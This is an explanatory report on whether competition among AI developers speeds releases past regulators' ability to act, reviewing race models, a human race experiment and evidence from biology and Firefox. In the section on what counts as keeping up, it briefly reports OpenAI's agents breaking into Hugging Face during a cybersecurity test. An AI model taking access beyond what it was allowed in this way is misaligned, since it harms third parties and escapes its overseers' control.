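# How competition shortens AI release cycles, and whether regulators can keep up

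## What it means for AI releases to outpace regulators

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Products that run on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. A handful of companies develop these models, nearly all in the United States or China, and over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Governments have started to regulate the models, but a common complaint is that they cannot keep up because AI companies compete so hard that new models reach the public before any government has had time to write rules for them, test them or enforce existing laws.

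On 27 September 2026, The New York Times published "As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind". According to the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the newspaper concluded after more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. Laws from two years earlier were having limited effect, bills stalled without a vote, and a British member of Parliament told the paper that governments think in years, not weeks or months. The UN panel had reached a similar conclusion in July, writing that AI development "is outpacing prior expert assessments and regulatory cycles". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a press release in which the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said: "AI capabilities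 are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt."

All of that could be true even if there were only one AI company and its research was going well. The claim about competition also requires that rivalry makes developers release sooner than they otherwise would, that the earlier release leaves less time for scrutiny, and that regulators cannot do their work in the time that remains. Each of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

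To say that competition speeds up releases is to say that a company released a model sooner than it would have without a close competitor, and nobody can observe that alternative. Frequent releases don't establish the claim, because cheaper chips or better training methods would also make releases more frequent. Competition might even delay some releases, if a company feared that a botched launch would drive its customers to a competitor.

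An earlier release does not necessarily reduce scrutiny, because a company can shorten training instead of testing, or begin testing on unfinished versions. The quantity to watch is the testing window, meaning the time testers have with a finished or nearly finished model before its release. It can shrink even when a company releases no more often than before.

Whether regulators have enough time depends on what they need to do and whether they must do it before release. A rule already in force binds a company on release day without further action by officials. An extra month before release doesn't help an agency that has no right to see the model.

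The two problems call for different remedies. If fear of rivals sets release dates, an agreement among developers to slow down together could give regulators time to catch up. If the bottleneck is an agency's staff or legal powers, the same agreement would delay releases but achieve little else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, says in a single sentence of its summary that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management and makes it harder for institutions to build governance capacity. But evidence that companies are under pressure doesn't show that governments are weak, or vice versa.

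Rivalry between nations can affect regulators directly. Parekh notes that President Trump has said regulation would hurt innovation and cede ground to China. A government that reasons this way may write fewer rules or give its agencies weaker powers, and those agencies would then fall behind even if no company moved up a release date.

### What happens in a release

Bengio and colleagues describe a release as a series of stages, which overlap and often repeat. The developer collects and cleans training data. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and keeps testing and refining it until it meets its specifications. The developer then builds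 the model into a system, with an interface, filters against harmful content and perhaps tools such as web access. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such parts.

Developers can also widen access in steps. A developer can let its own staff use the system first, then offer staged access, which admits selected outsiders before the general public. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held its Mythos model at this stage in April 2026 after warning, in Parekh's summary, that it was too dangerous to release. General access comes last and takes one of two forms. Users reach a closed model through a website or a programming interface, while the company keeps the model itself. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and the developer can never recall them.

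Developers keep fine-tuning a model after launch and connect it to new databases, so it gains abilities without repeating all of pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. The model that testers examined in March may therefore differ slightly from the one people use in June. Most measurements of release intervals rely on the dates of big launches, so they can miss changes that matter to regulators. They can also overstate change, since many updates alter nothing a regulator would care about.

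It is also unclear which date to count from. Customers count from when a model becomes generally available, but a regulator worried about what happens inside the company would have to count from the start of internal use. Bengio and colleagues point out that this is the part of the process the public and policymakers know least about.

### What a regulator does

Regulators write rules, examine products and act against breaches, and they do these jobs at very different speeds. Saying that "governments are too slow" tends to obscure these differences.

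Writing a rule is slow, but one rule can cover many products. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in early 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Examining a model takes less time, but it must be repeated for every new model, and it requires access and people who know what to look for. The UN panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow rapid change and adapt their rules to it. Enforcement can be quick where the law gives an agency clear powers, but it usually starts after something has gone wrong, when, as Bengio and colleagues observe, fixing the problem disrupts operations. Delays in one task can also hold up another, since inspectors cannot act quickly under a law that does not exist yet.

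Three public bodies deal specifically with frontier models. CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. None of them looks large for its task. Parekh puts the Commission's AI safety unit at about 40 people, and Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the American centre has been renamed twice and is still part of the Commerce Department.

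### Older accounts of the same trouble

Well before chatbots, legal scholars worried that technology was changing faster than the law that governs it. They call this the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, did much to establish the term with a book he co-edited in 2011. He argued that many laws are written as if the technology they cover will not change, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise them had been getting slower.

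*The Pacing Problem Is Structural* (Diallo, 2026) argues that the gap comes from how AI development and lawmaking work, and has little to do with a lack of will. Better models attract users and capital, the capital buys computing power, and the computing power trains better models. Lawmaking is deliberately slowed by consultation, precedent and judicial review, because people want laws to be well considered and mistakes to be reversible. Diallo thinks a legislature that worked at the speed of model releases would be dangerous. This explains well why parliaments are slow, but it is a weaker explanation for agencies, which can act under powers that a parliament gave them years before. Diallo also claims that the self-reinforcing system will always outrun the self-restraining one, but bases this on an analogy with feedback loops rather than on a record of cases.

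Regulators would face another difficulty even if they could pass rules overnight. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society can easily change it, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is hard and expensive.

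Regulators can lose their leverage over AI quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to the UN panel, while the internet took about 15 years from the start of the World Wide Web to reach a billion. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once they have released it. They have more control over closed models, which they can alter or switch off if they run them themselves, but some of those models' abilities still spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one.

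Recent scientific reports restate Collingridge's dilemma as a problem of evidence. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to limit the damage if capabilities jump. Bengio and colleagues kept the idea in 2026 and added that early action can entrench interventions that do not work. The UN panel uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean that policymakers need evidence but that by the time it exists it may be too late to decide. This version omits the cost of acting too soon, so someone who reads only the UN's account could easily take it as an argument for early regulation, which the original is not.

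However, how quickly evidence arrives depends partly on policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of proof for regulation leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation and protect industry. They propose starting with rules that help people identify and study the risks. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all have substantial room to pursue them. These rules would shorten the wait for evidence, but some evidence would still have to come from real use, because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave there.

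### What would count as keeping up

The standard objection is that "law lags behind technology" is too vague to test. Law nearly always comes after the thing it regulates, and nobody wants statutes about products that no one has thought of. *AI explained*, a UN News article (Dickinson, 2026), opens with the statement that AI "is moving faster than governments can keep up". This raises the question of how to compare the two speeds, since benchmark scores and acts of parliament do not share a scale.

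*Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, divides the supposed race between law and technology into four problems. A new technology may need a new rule, or it may be unclear how existing rules apply, or those rules may cover too much or too little, or they may no longer serve a purpose. The complaints that Parekh relays from the New York Times are a mixture of these. Two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, drafted a bill in April 2026 to require safety tests of AI models, but it was on hold five months later, so the US still lacked such a rule. The EU did have a law, the AI Act, but the Commission had proposed it 18 months before ChatGPT, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Then in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The AI Act largely exempts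 research and testing before release, so it was unclear whether it covered the case. Congress might have passed the Trahan–Obernolte bill if it had moved faster, but greater speed would not have removed the EU's exemption.

The claim that AI releases outpace regulators can be tested only if it names a regulatory task and a deadline. The sensible deadline is when the harm that the task is meant to prevent would occur. A regulator keeps up if the rule is in force, the test complete or the remedy in place before then, provided that the measure is relevant to that harm.

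By this standard, the release date doesn't determine whether a regulator is in time. An agency can step in a week after a launch and still be in time if criminals need months to learn how to misuse the model. Even a review finished before launch can be too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so an inspection just before release would have come too late to prevent it. Open-weight models leave regulators the least time, because any remedy that depends on withdrawing the model has to come before the first download.

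The standard is harder to apply to harms that have not happened yet. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that for some of the gravest ones the evidence consists of laboratory studies, modelling and theory, so the deadline is a guess. A count of known cases will also tend to make regulators look slower than they are. Anyone can check whether a regulator was late for a harm that occurred, but the count will miss many harms that a rule or a test prevented, because they have no date and usually make no headlines.

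## Why competitors trade safety for speed: the formal models

Since at least 2013, researchers have used game theory to build mathematical models of how careful an AI company would be with and without rivals. Game theory works out what each party will do when its best choice depends on the choices of others. The models show when competition would make developers less careful and when it would not, but they are not evidence that any company cuts corners.

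### One race with one prize

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

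Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.3 in capability, and its rival takes no precautions. The rival's score is then its full capability, so the leader wins only if it keeps s below 0.3. If it chooses a value just under 0.3, it wins, but causes a disaster about 70% of the time. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader must keep s below 0.1 to win, and the risk rises to about 90%. This increase comes entirely from the rival being closer, since the leader's skill and intentions and the danger of the technology are unchanged.

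How much risk a rival will take depends on how much it minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster, so a team will take any chance of winning. With less enmity, it stops cutting safety sooner. To overtake a leader with safety s and lead Δ, the rival has to lower its own safety to s − Δ, so winning is worth s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can maintain, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.3 can maintain a safety level of 0.6.

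This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what teams know: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by skimping on precautions.

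The first case is the simplest. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won one race in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those races it now runs a higher risk. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2. The formulas for all three cases give these risks of disaster:

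| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In the model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. This makes the percentages very high, so only the comparisons between them mean much. Reducing enmity or increasing µ never makes the race more dangerous. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in those cases, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

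Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is neck and neck with another has a reason to drop its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to choose for the average case. The paper's abstract states as a general rule that more information increases the danger, but the results don't always follow it. When ability matters little and enmity is moderate, as in the fourth row, the race is safer when every team knows all teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own, because a weak team that sees a strong rival far ahead can stop taking risks that would gain it nothing.

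This race model has no time dimension, so it predicts that companies will take less care but not that they will release AI models more often. If most of that care is testing, the race model is more relevant to how long companies test each AI model than to how often they release one, and the measure to track is the gap between the top two developers.

### A race in many steps

AI companies compete repeatedly, selling products along the way and adjusting to what their rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W steps. At each step a developer either follows safety procedures, which costs money, or ignores them and moves faster by a factor s (here s is a speed, unlike in the earlier model). Each step brings some market income, and whoever finishes first also wins a much larger prize. A developer that ignored safety throughout loses everything with probability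 p. Developers then tend to copy whoever is earning more, and the simulation tracks which behaviour spreads.

When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two developers share the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe, but the unsafe pair reaches it s times faster and loses it with probability p. Both developers are therefore better off being safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. However, safe behaviour spreads only if p exceeds a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

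If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful out of self-interest, so a rule changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off working safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Regulation helps in this range, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Below 33%, developers do best by taking the risk, so a safety rule only slows them down. With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the range where developers are careful voluntarily disappears, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat the safe ones.

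The claim that regulation can do harm is based on the developers' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the industry who suffer from a disaster. An extension of the model spreads the damage over all participants in the race and gets similar results, but it leaves out the same people. A government that counted them would want safety rules at a lower risk than 33%.

In a long race, the final prize is so distant that income from each step matters more. Safe behaviour then dominates if the risk of a setback, or the chance that others discover unsafe work, is high enough. There is still a dilemma zone, but it is reversed, with developers more cautious than would be best for their joint payoff. A regulator would therefore need to know which kind of race it faced to tell whether a rule would help. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) have since tried a version of the game on human players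 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

### Races between states

Unlike companies, governments may regard a rival's success as a threat to their security, which in these models means high enmity. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the basic set-up of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the highest score always wins. A higher score now only improves the odds, and a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets by how much. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, its chance of winning is 52% when m is 1 and 99% when m is 50.

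More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a large gain in the chance of winning. Luck also changes the result about information. Public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge, unless the race is highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close drop their precautions, and with enough luck the first effect is larger. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for something that works. By that standard, a race to scale up a known training method would be more dangerous than a race to find a new one.

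In an extension of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster. The more the loser's carelessness matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because safety becomes a public good. Each state benefits from the other's precautions and so has less reason to take its own. This seems closer to current AI development, in which several developers release models of similar ability, than a race in which the runner-up poses no risk.

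A state's beliefs about its rival can matter more than the rival's actions. During the Second World War, some physicists on the American atomic bomb project feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. The project went ahead partly because the US government did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

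In the models so far, risk tends to be highest when the race is closest, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds exceptions. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better or deploy it, choosing between a more powerful version and a safer one. A laggard that is far behind, or not very hostile, waits until it has caught up. But a capable laggard that badly wants to win is willing to sacrifice safety, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. Keeping a hostile rival slightly behind could therefore increase the danger.

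Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states that had settled for a safer, less powerful version may switch to a powerful one once it becomes somewhat less likely to cause a disaster. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. That level is higher when enmity is low, because hostile states already use the dangerous version and so cannot respond by switching to it.

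Rivals can also bargain over the gap between them. In *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside authority because each side does better by keeping it.

### Rivals that watch each other

Unlike the one-shot race, two models from 2026 let companies see a rival slow down and respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm earns profits continuously, earning more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is. As the more advanced firm continues, the risk grows of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk disappears only once both have stopped.

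Developing its technology a little longer raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but also risks losing all of them. The firm wants to stop when the risk exceeds the percentage gain. Competition makes the gain larger, since better technology also takes market share from the rival. In one of the paper's examples, a developer whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two evenly matched firms can go as far as 3.5. They don't go further because, at that point, each would stop if it saw that the other had stopped. Both know this, so either can end the race by stopping first.

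The argument depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If there is a delay, the first firm to stop falls behind while its rival continues and the danger remains. With a long enough delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. With a short delay, the firms overshoot the limit only slightly.

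Doubts about the rival are worse. Suppose each firm thinks the other might never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster news that a rival has stopped can do harm before it does good. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. If news takes longer than 2.3 time units on average, both firms can agree to stop at once. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.6 units, a firm does better by stopping first. Cooperation is possible at 8% because the example assumes extreme danger, with a disaster expected after one time unit of racing. The pattern, in which cooperation fails and then returns as news gets faster, is more informative than the figures.

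In the second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and start again. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of AI safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster can strike at any time, but only when the leading firm is above the threshold. The firms can race at full speed or they can pace, meaning that they advance together at the speed of the threshold. Several heads of AI companies backed a slowdown of this kind in September 2026.

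Suppose a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms pace, meaning they slow down from full speed to g, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing is better for both only if the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes when both race, exceeds this loss. A firm that slows down alone against a rival that always races gives up more, (1 − g)α. If the hazard is between these two losses, both firms pacing and both firms racing are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the losses are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each firm's payoff is 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race, but neither firm can reach the better outcome by slowing down alone if the other is committed to racing.

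Below the lower value, racing is the only equilibrium. Even when this risk is low, it measures only the threat to the firms' own profits, and the harm to everyone else could be far larger. If the safety threshold moves faster, with g rising from 0.5 to 0.9, the two values fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. Interpreted in terms of institutions, this means that a quicker regulator would also weaken the firms' reason to race, though not remove it entirely. In the version of the model where the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough risk however fast the threshold moves.

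AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals learn of progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between development and deployment, during which a firm can break a pacing agreement unseen. If g is 0.5 and the lag is six months, the firm gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag at which pacing holds is about 0.6 time units, and at a hazard of 0.6 it is less than 0.1. Outside inspectors who report on internal models would shorten the lag. A shorter lag can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium too.

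The 2013 model and the 2026 models reach different conclusions about information because they concern different facts. In the 2013 model, it is safer for teams not to know how capable their rivals are, since they can learn from this that the race is close. In the 2026 models, openness mostly helps, because a firm that knows whether a rival has slowed down can reward restraint and punish a breach. A rule that requires companies to disclose their internal progress would reveal both facts, so it could either increase or reduce safety.

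### What happens without the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues model a race with a single prize, in which safety always reduces speed, no one is liable for damage and there are no customers. Each of these assumptions makes competition look more dangerous, and each is at least partly false for AI companies.

When there is a single prize, a small lead is so dangerous because a team that comes second has nothing of its own to protect. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop because they have continuing profits to lose. How much further competition pushes them depends on the market. In the example with stops at 1.9 and 3.5, firms compete for shares of a prize and go up to 80% further than a lone developer would. In another example, Fudenberg and Koh use a standard textbook market in which better technology lowers costs, and competition takes firms only 15% further. A bigger market makes these firms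 stop earlier, because they already earn comfortable margins and gain proportionally less from further progress.

Continuing profits do not always help. If the danger persists after firms stop, stopping no longer protects their profits, and a high but constant risk will not end the race. Such a risk can even prolong the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have little reason to be careful. Beliefs about the prize also matter. A company that expects the first truly general AI to decide everything will behave as in a short race, even if it earns a good income from subscriptions. Han and colleagues suggest that talk about how near such an AI is could itself change how developers behave.

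The second assumption is that safety reduces speed, which is why the model subtracts s from c. Some safety work does slow a release, such as waiting for outside testers. Other work improves the product, and Stafford and colleagues accept that the design that gives a state the greatest advantage may sometimes also reduce some of the shared risks. If safety did not reduce speed, every team in the 2013 model would choose complete safety, no matter how close the race. If it reduced speed by half as much as the model assumes, the effect would be the same as doubling µ, which lowers the risk from 67% to 42% for two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities. Research that makes testing faster can therefore achieve some of what an agreement to slow down would. The risk of a switch to more powerful versions remains, but it arises when the technology itself becomes safer, which faster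 testing does not necessarily bring about.

Suppose the same model includes liability, so that a developer that causes a disaster must pay damages worth as much as the prize. A rival with maximum enmity, which would otherwise accept any chance of success, now loses money on average if that chance is below 50%. It therefore won't go below a safety level of 0.5, and a leader who is 0.1 ahead can choose 0.6 instead of 0.1. A smaller lead still reduces safety, but safety no longer falls to zero as the lead disappears. Fudenberg and Koh similarly note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they bore some of society's losses. But damages only deter a company that can pay them, so liability works worst for the largest disasters, which are the ones these models are about.

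Customers who care about reliability can reverse this result by making safety more profitable. In the model by Han and colleagues, buyers reject a product if they discover it is unsafe, and a safe competitor then gets the whole market for that step. The calculations here use the paper's values (a market worth 4 per step, a safety cost of 1 and a speed advantage of 1.5) and leave aside the final prize and the risk of a setback. If buyers never detect unsafe work, an unsafe developer earns more per step than a safe one, whether its rival is safe (2.4 versus 1) or unsafe (2 versus 0.6). If buyers detect unsafe work 60% of the time, a safe developer earns slightly more than an unsafe one against a safe rival (1 versus 0.96) and much more against an unsafe rival (2.04 versus 1.28).

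For this to work, buyers have to be able to tell safer products from less safe ones, and the income at stake has to be large compared with the final prize. Buyers can notice when a chatbot invents facts, but they can less easily notice that it would help a stranger make a weapon, because that harm falls on someone else. In the short version of the race, which has 100 steps, the final prize is worth 100 per step, so a developer that expects to win it can still come out ahead after losing a market worth 4.

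## What experiments and other industries show about haste

Researchers have studied how people behave when they compete by putting volunteers through a simulated race and by examining real rivalries in other fields. The most useful field evidence comes from studies of biologists who hurry to publish before other labs and of a web browser whose developers sped up releases while losing users to a competitor.

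### A race game with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them up. Each player ran an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. After the fifth round and each later one, the game had a 20% chance of ending, so players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round also paid up to 2.4 units. The rates were the same as in Han and colleagues' model when buyers never detect unsafe work, so an unsafe move always earned more than a safe one.

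The risk fell only on the player who took it. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Someone who won the 90% version after making unsafe moves half the time had a 45% chance of losing those earnings.

These rules make a small edge very tempting. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe earn 59 units each (half the prize plus 1 unit per round). If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player takes the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the 90% version, so the expected payoff is about 99. If both play unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7 units in the 90% version, but 61 in the 10% version, slightly more than if both had been safe.

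Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions publicly, which stops researchers from choosing whichever result looks best afterwards. They expected players to choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. Both predictions failed. Players chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. The researchers then added the 10% version, where the figure was 64%. That difference is small, given that the expected payoff from mutual unsafe play is about nine times higher in the 10% version than in the 90% version.

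They next searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players copied each other. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. The link was weaker in a regression of the type they had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, and it narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

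The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had played safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out players' first-round moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates are reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

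The result on falling behind came from looking for patterns after seeing the data, which will turn up some by chance, so it should count for little until someone repeats it with new players. The copying result is more reliable, but it is only a correlation, because each choice depended on the whole history of the game. Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a simulation in which successful strategies spread. It reproduces the broad pattern, but they chose its strategies after seeing the same data, so it isn't independent support.

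A more basic limit is that every player had a rival. The experiment varied the risk but not the competition, so it cannot show that competition makes people less careful. Testing that would require a comparison group that played alone or for a smaller prize. The researchers' advice to reduce competitive pressure is consistent with their results, but they didn't test it.

### Biologists who race to publish

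*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines real competition among structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A lab grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model that fits the resulting data. Researchers then deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. The archive keeps dates and quality scores for every structure, so Hill and Stein could see who hurried and how well they worked.

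Hill and Stein measured quality with three scores that the archive calculates or checks itself. The scores measure how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model predicts data held back from the fitting, and how many of the model's bond angles are implausible. For speed, they used the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the often lengthy work of growing crystals. They counted a race if a second team had already deposited its structure of the same protein when the first team's came out. They estimated how much scientists would want to solve each protein by predicting its paper's citations from facts known beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein.

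They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). The sought-after ones were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6%. Labs finished them about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The same lead scientist's work was also worse on more sought-after proteins, so the result doesn't come only from careless people choosing glamorous projects.

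Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the lower quality of work on important proteins. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecules, a good predictor of difficulty, the effect on quality shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared other labs with structural genomics consortia, which have less reason to race. The consortia receive public money to map as wide a range of proteins as possible, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs. The two groups did work of similar quality on obscure proteins, but other labs fell further behind as the proteins became more important. Using the consortia as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition took more than four months off the work on sought-after proteins and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

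The consortia also show that fast work can be good. They finished structures more than a year sooner on average, largely because they rarely wrote papers, and their scores were somewhat better, though their proteins were simpler. They had no reason to rush the projects that mattered most.

Structures that were actually in a race took about five months less than the others, but their quality was practically the same, which fits less well with the idea that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein attribute this to scientists responding to the races they fear, since most don't know whether a rival exists until it publishes. This is plausible, but it means the case against competition relies on indirect comparisons. One of these compares human proteins with other proteins. Human proteins attract more interest because of their medical uses, and they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to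 be in a race. Hill and Stein estimate that this much extra competition shortened the work by two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate is valid only if nothing else about human proteins affects quality.

In an experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some, at random, that another team was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, while the others said 17. They also planned only 3.4% fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. More than 8,000 researchers from a range of scientific fields gave broadly similar answers. Stated plans are weaker evidence than behaviour, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks. Still, a rival seems to shorten a project by much more than it reduces the checking.

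Much of the damage was temporary, because later teams published better versions of many structures and closed about three quarters of the quality gap. An improved version took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the new team usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Using a figure of around $120,000 per structure, and allowing for higher and lower estimates, Hill and Stein put the cost of these repairs since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. They leave open whether science would be better off with less competition, since rivalry also makes people work harder.

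### Firefox's six-week releases

Mozilla used to release a major version of its Firefox browser about once a year. In March 2011 it switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google Chrome, which already released quickly and was taking market share from Firefox. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) compared versions from before and after the change, using bug records and Firefox's automatic crash reports.

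After adjusting for the shorter time between releases, Khomh and colleagues saw almost no difference in the number of bugs found after a release. Developers fixed bugs faster, but fixed a smaller share and left harder ones for later versions. The new versions also crashed sooner after users opened them, possibly because developers were merging code from different branches more often. By August 2011, about 2,600 bug reports had sat untouched since the last of the old-style releases five months earlier.

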